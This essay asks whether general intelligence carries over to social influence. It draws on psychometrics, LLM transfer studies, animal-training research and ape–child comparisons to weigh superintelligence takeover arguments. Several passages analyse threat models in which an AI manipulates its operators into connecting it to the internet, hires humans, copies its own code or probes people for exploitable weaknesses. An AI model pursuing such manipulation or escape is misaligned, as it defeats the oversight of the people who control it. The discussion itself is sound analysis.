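# Does general intelligence carry over to social tasks and to dealings with other species?

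## What general intelligence means and what its transfer would require

In writing about artificial intelligence, "general intelligence" often means the ability to achieve goals across many kinds of task. Many arguments about advanced AI assume that a system with enough general intelligence would also be good at understanding, persuading and steering other minds. Critics reply that a brilliant person cannot persuade a cat to get into a carrier, and that the most intelligent people seldom hold the most power.

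Some of this disagreement is about what "general intelligence" means. In the broad sense, it includes the ability to handle social tasks by definition. Psychologists who study test scores often use the phrase more narrowly, to mean a statistical quantity called g. People can switch between the two meanings during an argument without anyone noticing.

### What g is

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. The table shows invented correlations between four tests. A correlation of 1 would mean that people have the same relative standing on both tests, and 0 would mean that their scores are unrelated.

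| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Mental rotation | Digit recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mental rotation | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit recall | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Loading on g | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables that could reproduce such a table. Here one variable, called g, is enough. Each test has a "loading", its correlation with g, and multiplying two tests' loadings gives the correlation between them (for example, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56). Real tables are messier, with clusters of verbal or spatial tests that correlate more strongly with one another, but they also yield a general factor.

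The table can't show that brains contain some one thing, such as speed or energy, that people have more or less of. Kovacs and Conway (2019), two psychologists who reject g as a real mental ability, point out that a general factor follows mathematically once all the correlations are positive, so g mostly restates the pattern it seems to explain. They compare it to socioeconomic status, which summarizes a person's income and education but doesn't cause them. They propose that different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes, and that a few of these, such as keeping attention on the task, limit performance on nearly all tests. This would also explain why test scores correlate less among high scorers, who are less limited by these shared processes and differ mainly in particular skills. The weaker correlation matters for arguments about very capable minds because, even among humans,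 excellence in one area is a weaker guide to the rest near the top.

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) shows that a common factor can also arise from abilities that start out unrelated. In the model, each ability grows towards its own limit K, and each of the other abilities boosts that growth with strength M. For example, a child with better short-term memory finds better strategies, which in turn make the memory more efficient. With just two abilities, growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + M·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + M·x₁. If the two limits are uncorrelated across people and have equal variance, the final abilities still correlate at 2M/(1 + M²), which is about 0.55 when M is 0.3. A psychologist who tested only the adults would find a positive correlation and, with more abilities, a g factor, even though nothing in the model corresponds to g.

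*Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested whether children develop this way, using data from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The general factor strengthened only slightly up to about age ten, and a second measure suggested that much or all of that rise came from differences in the number of tests each age group took. The result did not confirm the theory, though the paper reports important limitations. Even if children don't develop this way, the same table of correlations can come from one cause or from many.

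### The charisma argument

Writers who worry about advanced AI usually say that they don't mean g by "general intelligence". *General intelligence*, an explainer on the topic, describes the relevant quantity as whatever separates humans from chimpanzees, rather than one human from another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long made the same distinction. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he likened differences in g to millimetres of height among a species of giants (Yudkowsky, 2008).

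Yudkowsky's best-known argument about social skill follows from this. In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, he mocks people who say that professional success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". He and his co-author Nate Soares repeat the point in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that nerds don't run the world, but they use "intelligence" to mean everything that human brains have and mouse brains lack, which includes the ability to sway a crowd as well as the ability to design a bridge.

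This seems right as an account of what the broad term covers. But if social skill is part of general intelligence, nobody can call a system generally intelligent on its record in mathematics and code alone, until it has also shown some social skill. Someone who argues that a system is generally intelligent because of its proofs, and will therefore be a superb manipulator, uses a narrow meaning of the term to reach the first claim and the broad one to reach the second.

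The fact that charisma and algebra both come from the brain is weak evidence that general intelligence carries over to social tasks, because abilities that depend on the same organ can still be separate. Brain damage sometimes takes away one specific ability and spares others, which van der Maas and colleagues list among the classic objections to an older theory of g.

MIRI's essay credits a single "trick" with curing smallpox, building aeroplanes, cultivating wheat and taming fire. If one general power is behind all of these, it may also be behind charisma, and a machine with that power would then have charisma too. But every human who has had the power also grew up among other humans, with years of daily practice at reading and influencing them, so we can't tell from human history what the power would do without that practice.

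The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objects to the broad definition in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across many domains, Patel (2026) argues, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. This is a good objection to measuring intelligence by goals achieved. It has less force if intelligence is measured by what a person could achieve from a given starting position, because much of what Stalin could do came with his office. Patel's other point matters more for AI. Developers are making systems smarter by training them on particular valuable tasks such as coding, and he thinks such skill is not strongly correlated with power. He gives historical examples but no measurements on AI systems.

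### Strength in one task as evidence about another

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) make the most general case against inferring ability in one area from ability in another. They accept a broad definition of intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. But they argue against putting minds on a single scale, because there are enormously many possible goals and environments and no correct way to sort and weight them. Two equally reasonable weightings could give the same system very different scores. Humans look like the natural standard only because we favour tasks we happen to be good at.

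They expect AI to be "strange" intelligence, superhuman at some things and poor at others that people find easy, because its architecture and history are so unlike ours. An image classifier may work well on a huge range of pictures and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They see that mistake as a blind spot, like the ones optical illusions reveal in us, whereas on a linear picture of intelligence it shows that the system is nowhere near human level. On their view, neither a bizarre failure on one task nor a high IQ score settles whether a system has general intelligence.

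The argument about weighting shows that no single number is the right summary of abilities, but it doesn't show that the abilities are unrelated. Height and weight have no natural common scale either, yet taller people tend to be heavier. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the claim that human intellectual skills correlate poorly. That claim is weak, since even Kovacs and Conway, who reject psychological g, call the positive correlations a robust finding. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a better point when they note that those correlations are a fact about one species. If the correlations come from a bottleneck in human attention, or from the way children's abilities strengthen each other, a machine that has neither need not show them. So we can infer a machine's social skill from a strong mathematics score only after someone has measured how the two correlate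 in systems of that kind.

### Correlation, sufficiency and learning

"Intelligence carries over to social tasks" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The correlation claim is that people with more general ability are, on average, better at social tasks. For example, adults with higher reasoning scores might also judge more accurately what other people feel. The strength of that link in humans has to be measured, and a modest link would still allow for many brilliant people with poor social skills. The claim is also consistent with the fact that physicists don't rule the world. A trait can matter a great deal even if the people at the top don't have the most of it, as one of Patel's readers suggested by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

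The sufficiency claim, which is much bolder, holds that enough general ability yields social skill without practice or data specific to social tasks. An example would be a system trained only on mathematics and code that bargained shrewdly the first time it met a human buyer. Today's language models can't provide a clean example because they learn from vast amounts of human writing, which is full of people flattering, threatening and misunderstanding each other.

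The learning claim, which falls between these, is that a strong general learner picks up social skill quickly once it has practice or data. A reader who replied to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested something like this, saying that an AI trained on the right data could in principle combine a great physicist's abstract understanding with a Trump's feel for people. If the learning claim is true, a system's success depends on how much of the right data exists and how fast the system can get feedback from it. Both may be very different for human conversation and for whale calls.

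Transfer means that ability gained or shown in one domain improves performance in another. Researchers have tested it directly in language models, though not for social tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models with strong mathematics results and found that most failed to carry their gains over to other domains. They then trained one base model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One copy imitated worked solutions from a stronger model (supervised fine-tuning). The other wrote its own attempts and received a reward for correct answers (reinforcement learning). Average mathematics scores rose from 27.7 to 49.8 with the better of two versions of imitation and to 53.8 with reinforcement learning. But on four tests that need little step-by-step reasoning, such as following instructions, the base model's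 average of 45.7 fell to 21.1 in the imitating copy and rose to 53.2 in the other. So whether the gains carried over depended on the training method, not only on how much mathematics the model learned.

Most of that last gain came from one conversational question-answering test, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2; instruction-following hardly changed. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics helped with other mathematics but did not readily transfer to code, science or logic, and the largest models got worse at one kind of logic puzzle. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) still describes the extent of transfer as actively debated. These experiments used fairly small models, and larger ones may behave differently. But if we don't yet know whether mathematics training helps with logic puzzles, we can't assume that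 it helps with social tasks.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Researchers have studied theory of mind more closely than any other social ability. It is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. The standard test is the false-belief task, in which participants predict the behaviour of someone who believes something untrue.

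In a well-known version, a child watches a scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back for her marble, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look first. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move. A child who says "the box" has answered from her own knowledge of where the marble is. The experimenter also asks where the marble is now and where it was at the start, to make sure a wrong answer doesn't come from losing track of the story.

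The test depends on Sally's belief being false. If her belief were true, a child could predict her behaviour from where the marble is, without considering what she thinks. A child, an ape or a language model could still pass without considering her beliefs, by following the rule "people look where they last put things", which gives the right answer, the basket. A careful experimenter therefore adds a version in which Sally watches the move through a window, so that the right answer is the box and the rule fails. A language model may also have seen the story many times in its training text, so a tester needs new variants.

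### From understanding to influence

Predicting where Sally will look doesn't change where she looks. Social influence is actual change in what others believe or do, and it takes more than understanding. Suppose a nurse sees that a surgeon is about to operate on the wrong knee. To stop him she has to get through roughly these steps:

1. Model the other. She works out that he believes it is the left knee, because someone mislabelled the scan.
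2. Predict. He will brush off a vague worry, but he will stop for a signed document.
3. Choose an act. She decides to show him the consent form.
4. Have a channel. She has to be in the room, and he has to hear her and be able to read the form.
5. Be trusted. He has to believe that the form is genuine and that she isn't confused.
6. Have something to offer or threaten. If he still won't stop, she can call the head of surgery.

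The first three steps involve thinking, and general ability might help with them directly. The last three depend heavily on her position. Patel treats these as more important when he says that power comes more from the authority and trust that get people to collaborate with you than from brilliant scheming. The essay *Intelligence as privilege escalation* also holds that the most politically powerful people are not the smartest, but it adds that charisma has a cognitive side we don't usually picture when we think of intelligence, so politicians may be smarter than they seem.

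Cleverness can help with the later steps too. A clever nurse may have spent years earning the surgeon's trust, or may know whom to call. But this takes time and opportunities. An observer who sees only that the operation went ahead can't tell whether the nurse misread the surgeon or he didn't listen to nurses. The steps can also substitute for one another to some extent, as when an armed robber gets a wallet with hardly any theory of mind.

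## Persuading cats and dogs: an analogy for superhuman AI

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on these superpowers, names them as intelligence amplification (improving its own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence Safety* (2019), the skills Bostrom has in mind include psychological modelling and persuasion. An AI on an isolated computer might use these to talk its operators into connecting it to the internet, or to win human supporters.

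Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, so an AI that merely outsold the best human salesman wouldn't qualify. He allows that a clever machine might lack social skills at first, and thinks that if it were good at AI research, it might use that ability to build them. This is closer to the learning claim than to the sufficiency claim, except that the AI would design its own training.

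### The critics' animals

In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk on his website, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski asks how Stephen Hawking would get his cat into a cat carrier. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Hawking is vastly more intelligent than his cat and knows a lot about how cats behave.
2. If the cat doesn't want to get into the carrier, there is nothing he can do about it.
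3. So a huge advantage in intelligence doesn't guarantee that you can get another creature to do what you want.
4. A superintelligent AI would be in a similar position. It would start out on a server without a body, it would have to talk to people to get anything done, and it might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat.
5. So there is no guarantee that it could get us to do what it wants.

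Bostrom's takeover story depends on the AI succeeding in manipulating us, and Cegłowski is right that a gap in intelligence doesn't establish this without further argument. The premises don't support the stronger conclusion that an AI would probably fail.

Cegłowski gives the same problem to Einstein, whom he describes as burly and muscular, to show that Hawking's disability doesn't explain the difficulty. Einstein would have to resort to force, which has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat might do well in the fight. So even an AI with a body might struggle. Cegłowski's last animal argument replaces the lone genius with an army. In the 1930s, he says, Australian troops with machine guns on fast pickup trucks set out to massacre the emus that were troubling farmers. The emus won by avoiding pitched battles and dispersing.

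In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman discuss "social manipulation". They point out that being much cleverer than a dog is of limited help when you want it to give up its bone, and the same goes for getting a toy away from a child. Intelligence has "diminishing returns" in such cases, meaning that each further bit of it helps less than the one before. Unlike Cegłowski's argument, this one allows that intelligence helps. An average adult will get more bones away from dogs than a toddler will, but a Nobel laureate probably won't do any better than the average adult. If persuading people is like this, an AI could be far cleverer than any human and only slightly more persuasive than a good human persuader.

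Barak and Edelman's point is about how much extra intelligence helps with persuasion, so it isn't refuted just because dogs sometimes give up their bones. However, they support it only with everyday experience, and their argument also depends on adult humans resembling dogs and small children in this respect.

### Getting a cat into a carrier

The second premise of the Hawking argument is a factual claim about cats, which vets have studied. Lydia Pratsch and colleagues at the University of Veterinary Medicine in Vienna ran a blinded, randomized trial with 22 cats that lived at the university. Stilwell (2018), in *Carrier Training Cats for Veterinary Visits*, reports that the researchers split the cats into two groups of 11, balanced for age, sex and shyness around people, and trained only one group to use a carrier. Then they took every cat on a mock visit to the vet. According to *Cats Trained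 to Use Their Carriers Find Vet Visits Less Stressful* (2019), the trained cats showed less stress. Training also makes the examination easier and the consultation shorter.

Owners can do something similar at home. *Tools for the Approach of Fear, Anxiety, and Stress*, a 2025 review of research on cats, recommends leaving the carrier open near the cat's favourite resting places and putting a little food inside. If the carrier appears only on the day of a vet visit, the cat may learn to hide when it sees it. The remedy is classical conditioning, which means pairing the carrier with things the cat likes until the cat expects something pleasant when it sees the carrier.

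In the experiment in *Investigating the effect a single dose of cannabidiol has on measures*, staff cued each cat to enter the carrier voluntarily. If the cat ignored the cue, someone it knew picked it up and put it in.

So premise 2 is false if Hawking has time to prepare and someone to put out the food. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* makes both points. Einstein doesn't need force if he has time for operant conditioning, which means rewarding the cat whenever it does what he wants. An AI that needed a cat in a carrier could hire a person online to put it there, "like anyone else". Similarly, Hawking could ask an assistant to pick up his cat instead of trying to outwit it.

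Cegłowski could answer that this isn't persuasion. He says that even if Hawking had devoted his whole career to feline motivation, he still couldn't have *talked* the cat into the carrier. He is right, because a cat can't respond to reasons, however clever the person giving them. If we count only persuasion by words, then, Hawking's failure is evidence of the cat's limits more than of the limits of intelligence. But a person who wants the cat in the carrier doesn't care whether it went in for a reason or for a piece of chicken.

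The carrier research is better evidence for Barak and Edelman's view. Following the advice takes patience and cat food, and there is no sign that a brilliant owner would do it better than an ordinary one. Knowing the method does help, and many owners don't know it. In one survey, mostly of people in the UK, 75% of respondents had never had advice from a vet on how to transport their cat. A clever owner without the advice may well do worse than a less clever one who has it.

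Humans know how to train animals because many people experimented and wrote down what worked. They have also bred dogs for thousands of years, which has changed what dogs want. So one person's extra intelligence may add little to their influence over a pet, even though human intelligence as a whole has added a great deal. Barak and Edelman similarly think that, since the invention of language, individual intelligence hasn't been the bottleneck on what humanity achieves, because people build on what earlier people learned. This would be a reason to expect an AI's influence to grow if it could run its own experiments and keep the results, because it would know more about what works even if it were no cleverer in each conversation.

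### The Emu War

Cegłowski tells the emu story partly as a joke (Australia, he says, "has never recovered"), but people repeat it as evidence, so it matters what actually happened. In late 1932, perhaps 20,000 emus were damaging crops around Campion in Western Australia, and a deputation of ex-soldiers asked the government for machine guns. The army sent Major Gwynydd Meredith with a couple of soldiers, two Lewis guns and about 10,000 rounds. They did mount a gun on a truck at one point, but the truck couldn't catch the birds and the ride was too rough for the gunner to shoot.

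The operation ran, with a break, from 2 November to 10 December. Meredith's final report gave 986 confirmed kills for 9,860 rounds, which is exactly ten rounds per bird, so the count may not be accurate. He also claimed that another 2,500 birds had died of their wounds. Whatever the true number, the emu population hardly changed, so Cegłowski is right that the operation failed. But he presents it as humans "using all their wiles and technology", when it was a few men with two guns for about five weeks. The emus also didn't need guerrilla tactics, since any frightened flock scatters when shot at.

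The government later turned down requests to send the army back and instead relied on paying hunters a bounty for each dead emu. Hunters claimed 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934, about 58 times Meredith's confirmed total, though probably over a much wider area. In Tasmania, emus had died out by about 1865, decades before the army used machine guns on emus.

The government had no way of influencing emus, but it could influence people with rifles by offering them the bounty. This is MIRI's reply about hiring help, on a larger scale. A planner who can't influence the animals can still influence other humans, and the government needed only an announcement and a budget to do so.

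MIRI also answers the emu argument by saying that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptive party. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and later with traps, poison and birth control. Scientists can now modify male mosquitoes so that they have only sons, who inherit the same modification, until too few females remain to sustain the population.

Australia's rabbits are a fairer test than its emus, because people fought them for much longer. For decades people shot rabbits and destroyed their warrens with limited success, and between 1901 and 1907 they built a long fence to keep rabbits out of farmland in the west. In 1950 scientists released the myxoma virus, which is usually fatal to rabbits. The population fell from an estimated 600 million to about 100 million in two years, then partly recovered because the survivors passed on their resistance. This supports MIRI's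 claim over a period of half a century, but it also shows that the rabbits could adapt without using intelligence.

The Australians killed emus and rabbits rather than getting them to believe or do what people wanted, so these episodes are evidence about conflict between species, not about social influence. If we apply them to AI anyway, a single attempt to win over a suspicious operator is more like the emu cull of November 1932, and years of use by millions of people are more like the campaign against the rabbits.

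### How people differ from cats

The strongest reply to the cat arguments is that humans differ from cats. The table lists five differences that bear on whether premise 4, the comparison, holds.

| | A person dealing with a cat | An AI dealing with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The cat can't follow an argument | Both can use the same language |
| Evolutionary history | Both are mammals and know hunger and fear | None in common |
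| Data about the target | Observation and some experiments | Vast amounts of human writing |
| Time | Weeks, if the owner plans ahead | One conversation, or millions |
| Physical control | The owner has the food, the door and the carrier | People have the hardware, at least at first |

The comparison fails badly on language. MIRI points out that people are far more social than cats and routinely act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so a speaker limited to text can persuade, hire or blackmail them. Language models already do some of this. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports experiments in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations.

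But the abilities that make people easier to persuade than cats also help them resist. Unlike a cat that has had a bad trip to the vet, people can warn each other. They can also ask a friend for a second opinion, make rules against doing what a persuader wants, and use AI themselves. Barak and Edelman argue that the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term plans and humans with AI tools. This fits Bostrom's standard, since he measures a superpower against the whole of civilization. People can also be easier to persuade than cats and still be very hard to persuade of some things, such as giving their house to a stranger who asks for it.

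The evolutionary comparison supports Cegłowski's argument. A person who sees a cat crouching at the back of a cupboard can guess that it is frightened, because people get frightened too. An AI has no such common ground with us. Cegłowski objects to the idea that intelligence is like processor speed, so that any sufficiently smart mind could emulate a simpler one however differently the two are built. His objection seems right, because a machine could be able to prove theorems without knowing how humiliation affects people.

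The analogy with cats is weak here because cats leave no written record for us to learn from. People have described their fears, grudges and weaknesses at length, and a superhuman AI could learn from those descriptions, as language models already do. To illustrate the scale, MIRI describes a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years, which adds up to 100,000 visits. MIRI estimates that the UK's National Health Service handles that many in 3.6 hours. A system that learned from one year of the service's records would have about 50,000 years of a doctor's experience.

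Still, the sum counts records, which may not contain what the learner needs. Medical notes often record whether the treatment worked, but ordinary text seldom shows whether a sentence changed the reader's mind, let alone whether a different sentence would have worked better. To learn that, a system needs feedback from attempts at persuasion. This also limits Bostrom's idea that an AI could build its own social skills through AI research. Such research could produce a better learner, but that learner would still need evidence about people.

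The more time it has, the more of that feedback it gets. Carrier training works because the cat meets the carrier many times and no single meeting matters much. An AI that has to get past a wary operator on the first attempt doesn't have that advantage. An AI that talks to millions of people can try many approaches and keep the ones that work, but its developers can also read the conversations and may notice what it is doing.

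In all the cat stories, the more intelligent party also has physical control, since it owns the carrier. An AI on a company's server is at first in the cat's position, because the people around it decide what it can reach and whether it stays on. MIRI thinks this matters less than it seems, because an internet connection is enough to trade stocks, hire workers, rent computers and copy one's own code. If so, a lot depends on whether the AI has the connection, which its owners decide before it has persuaded anyone. But if they have already given it the connection for ordinary work, it doesn't need to persuade them.

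### Humans as the cats, the cows or the ants

Other writers put humans in the animal's place. *AGI Analogies* (2018) imagines two cats who agree not to run across the room, whatever happens. A person with a laser pointer can break the agreement in seconds. The cats can't defend themselves, and they don't recognize the moving dot as an attack, because no cat would manipulate another cat like that. The essay suggests that an AI much smarter than us might find something that works on humans in the same way, perhaps a long sequence of vowels.

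This does show that a manipulator needn't use arguments, and that the victim may not see the trick coming. People also have responses they can't fully control, as optical illusions show. But the essay has no evidence that humans have a weakness as strong and as easy to trigger as a cat's urge to chase. People discovered that urge by watching cats, not by thought alone, and they had built lasers for other reasons. An AI looking for a human equivalent would probably also have to experiment on people, and people could notice the experiments. A laser pointer also only moves a cat across a carpet for a few minutes, whereas an AI that wanted control of a company would need many people to cooperate for years.

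The same essay gives cows as a second example. Cows get humans to feed and house them by tasting good, a strategy no human would have thought of. But the cows didn't think of it either. Their ancestors happened to taste good to humans, who fenced them in and bred them. So a less intelligent species had a huge effect on what a more intelligent one does without planning to. If anything, this suggests a weaker link between intelligence and influence. Cows are also an odd model of success, since humans kill them for food.

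In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer works through the reversed analogy in more detail. He uses imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants to explore how to give instructions to a superintelligent AI. In one memoir, the humans may help the ants only by giving them information. After much effort they tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and the ants die when a fungus arrives. In another, the humans may also take actions that ants would recognize, so they steer infected ants away from the colony. In a third, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants couldn't understand what an anteater farm is even if someone tried to tell them.

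These humans fail at explanation much as Hawking does with his cat, but they easily control what happens to the ants. If the gap between AI and us were that large, we might be unable to follow its reasons and still be easy to steer. It could also talk to us about things we do understand. The humans in the memoir can tell ants where the food is, and an AI doesn't have to explain new physics to get someone to transfer money.

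The memoirs are fiction, and they assume the humans' powers. Conitzer calls the analogy "very much broken" in one respect, since humans and ants both evolved whereas AI is our own creation. He says this doesn't matter for his purpose, which is to picture an outcome without explaining how it came about. It does matter for ours, because ants had no part in making humans and left no writings for them to study, whereas people choose what an AI learns from and can test it before they use it.

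Conitzer also suspects that many safety researchers don't have in mind a gap as large as the one between humans and ants. They may be thinking of a system that beats us on speed, scale or engineering but understands some things worse than we do, or of one that imitates people well enough to get things done without much understanding. The second kind of system would manipulate people effectively by imitating them. The ant analogy doesn't cover that case, since nobody has influenced an ant colony that way.

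It isn't obvious that AI's relation to humans would resemble humans' relation to ants. *Superintelligence 8* quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis to Bostrom's claim that humanity owes its power to a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis replies that the much larger increase earlier in animal evolution had no such effect. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't run their lives, and Davis suggests that a supercomputer may be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse, rather than as a human is to a mouse.

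Humans can write down what they learn about other animals and pass it on, which is how an ordinary cat owner comes to know about conditioning. Elephants have no way to do this with what they learn about mice. Language models start with a large written record of the creatures they deal with, so in this respect they resemble the cat owner more than the elephant.

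## Chimpanzees, orangutans and toddlers on the same tests

Humans decide whether chimpanzees live in forests, sanctuaries or laboratories. A common argument about AI is that we have this control because we are more intelligent, so a machine more intelligent than us would have similar control over us. Bostrom's claim about human brain size is one version. The argument is strongest if humans have more of a single general ability that gives us both our tools and our skill in dealing with other minds. Psychologists have tested whether this is true by giving apes and small children the same problems.

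### The 2007 experiment

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared two explanations of how human minds came to differ from those of other apes. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, humans do every kind of thinking more efficiently because our brains are about three times larger than those of other great apes. If so, children should beat apes by about the same margin on every kind of problem.

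According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans evolved special social skills for learning from other people and taking part in a culture, and these skills appear early in childhood. On this view, our other unusual abilities, such as mathematics, grow largely out of what children learn this way. If so, there should be an age, before school has had much effect, when children are no better than apes at dealing with objects but already much better at dealing with other minds.

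The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10 at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been using language for about a year. Each subject did 16 tasks alone with a human experimenter, for a total of three to five hours over several days.

Ten of the tasks were about the physical world. In one, the experimenter hid a reward and then moved it, and the subject had to keep track of it. The other six were about other minds. In the social learning task, the experimenter showed how to solve a simple but not obvious problem, and the subject then had a turn. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

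| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on the physical half, but the children got twice as many answers right on the social half. If a single general ability determined how well a subject did on both halves, the two groups should have done equally well on the social half too. So the children seem to have something that helps a lot with social problems and very little with physical ones. Herrmann and colleagues add that dogs show a similar split, since they do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones.

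The averages make the split look cleaner than it was. Children beat chimpanzees on three of the four causality tasks, such as using a noise to work out where a reward was. The chimpanzees caught up on the fourth, using a stick to reach a reward. Each subject had only one try, and 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, against 23% of the children. Without that task, the children would have scored about 80% on causality against the chimpanzees' 63%, and about five points higher on the physical half overall.

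Much of the gap on the social half of the tests comes from the social learning task, which had only three trials but counts for a third of the average. Without that task, the gap falls from 38 points to about 20. All three species did about equally well on one communication task, which involved pointing at a cup to ask for the reward in it.

Guessing also made differences harder to see on the physical tasks. Subjects could get the right answer by luck on 90% of them, but on only a third of the social tasks. With two cups to choose from, a subject who understands nothing still scores about 50%. But the physical tasks showed a difference between chimpanzees and orangutans, so they would probably have revealed a large human advantage too. The contrast between physical and social results remains despite these caveats, though "equal" on the physical tasks and "double" on the social ones overstates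 it.

Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that the causality scores may reflect an unusual human ability to understand causes that can't be seen, including other people's beliefs and intentions. That ability would be broader than social skill but narrower than being better at everything. The researchers suggest that even this ability may have evolved for understanding people and later extended to objects.

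### Were the tests fair to the apes?

Finding hidden food is much the same problem for a child and a chimpanzee, but a human demonstrator belongs only to the child's species. *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* (de Waal, Boesch and Horner, 2008) argues that using human experimenters put the apes at a disadvantage in the social half of the tests, where they did badly. The children also understood verbal instructions and had a parent beside them, who might have unintentionally given away answers. The apes were alone and confined. Apes do learn from watching a familiar ape, and experimenters have seen techniques spread within and between groups.

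In their reply, published with the letter by de Waal and colleagues, Herrmann's team say that most of these points apply to both halves of the battery, so they can't explain why the apes fell behind only on the social half. The exception is the use of a human experimenter, but wherever possible the team had chosen social tasks on which earlier studies found no substantial difference between human and ape partners. The children were also shyer with new people and objects than the apes were, and a subject's shyness didn't predict its social score. The only social learning study that had directly compared human and ape demonstrators found no difference.

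The point about both halves is inconclusive, because the same condition can affect one kind of task more than another. A parent nearby might make a child more willing to copy a stranger without making it better at tracking a hidden toy.

There is some evidence that such testing conditions affect the results. Boesch, in *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?* (2007), surveyed 23 publications that compared humans and chimpanzees on mental tasks. Humans did better in 13 of the 16 studies that put a physical barrier in front of only the chimpanzees, but in one of the other seven. They did better in 11 of the 12 studies that let a parent stay with the child, but in three of the other 11. Humans did better in all ten studies with both features and in none of the five with neither.

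These differences are large, but nobody assigned the features to studies at random, so the studies with barriers and parents may also have used different tasks. Herrmann's team cite in their defence Boesch's finding that using a human experimenter had no significant effect. This is a weak defence because nearly all the studies used human experimenters with the chimpanzees, leaving little to compare them with.

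The objection about barriers applies less to the 2007 experiment, because the children sat behind a window too. Haun (2016) says it is the only study he and his co-authors know of that compared social learning in children and other apes with barriers for both. He adds that it had no ape demonstrators.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, think upbringing is a bigger problem. The children had spent their lives among people who pointed at things and looked at them, and most of the apes hadn't. In an earlier experiment, children were better on average than apes at using a pointing gesture to find a hidden object. But two of the apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had grown up in human cultural environments and did about as well as the children. Two animals are a small sample, but they were the only apes in that experiment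 whose experience was comparable to the children's.

Leavens and colleagues also show how easily a difference in procedure can look like a difference between species. In one study, about half of the one-year-olds pointed at a toy they couldn't reach, while all the apes went up to the food before gesturing at it. The researchers concluded that only humans communicate from a distance in this way. But the toy was less than two metres from the children, while the food was six metres from the apes. When Leavens's team offered food to 166 chimpanzees at distances more like the children's, about half of them gestured from where they were.

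Upbringing affects human children too. In the research Boesch collected, most white middle-class Western children passed a false-belief test by age four, while most Mofu children in Cameroon passed by nine. Four-year-olds with two older siblings were 2.4 times more accurate than those with no siblings or only younger ones. This fits the learning claim well, because an older sibling gives a child a lot of practice with someone who wants and knows different things.

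Tomasello and Call (2008), in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, reply to Boesch that experimenters control for most of these problems. They say there is no evidence that captive apes have fewer mental skills than wild ones, and some evidence that apes raised by humans have more. They also see no evidence that Western middle-class children differ from others in basic abilities at very young ages. But their point about apes raised by humans supports Leavens and colleagues, because it suggests that some of the gap between apes and children comes from upbringing. The apes in the 2007 experiment had grown up in close contact with human carers, which isn't the same as growing up in a family.

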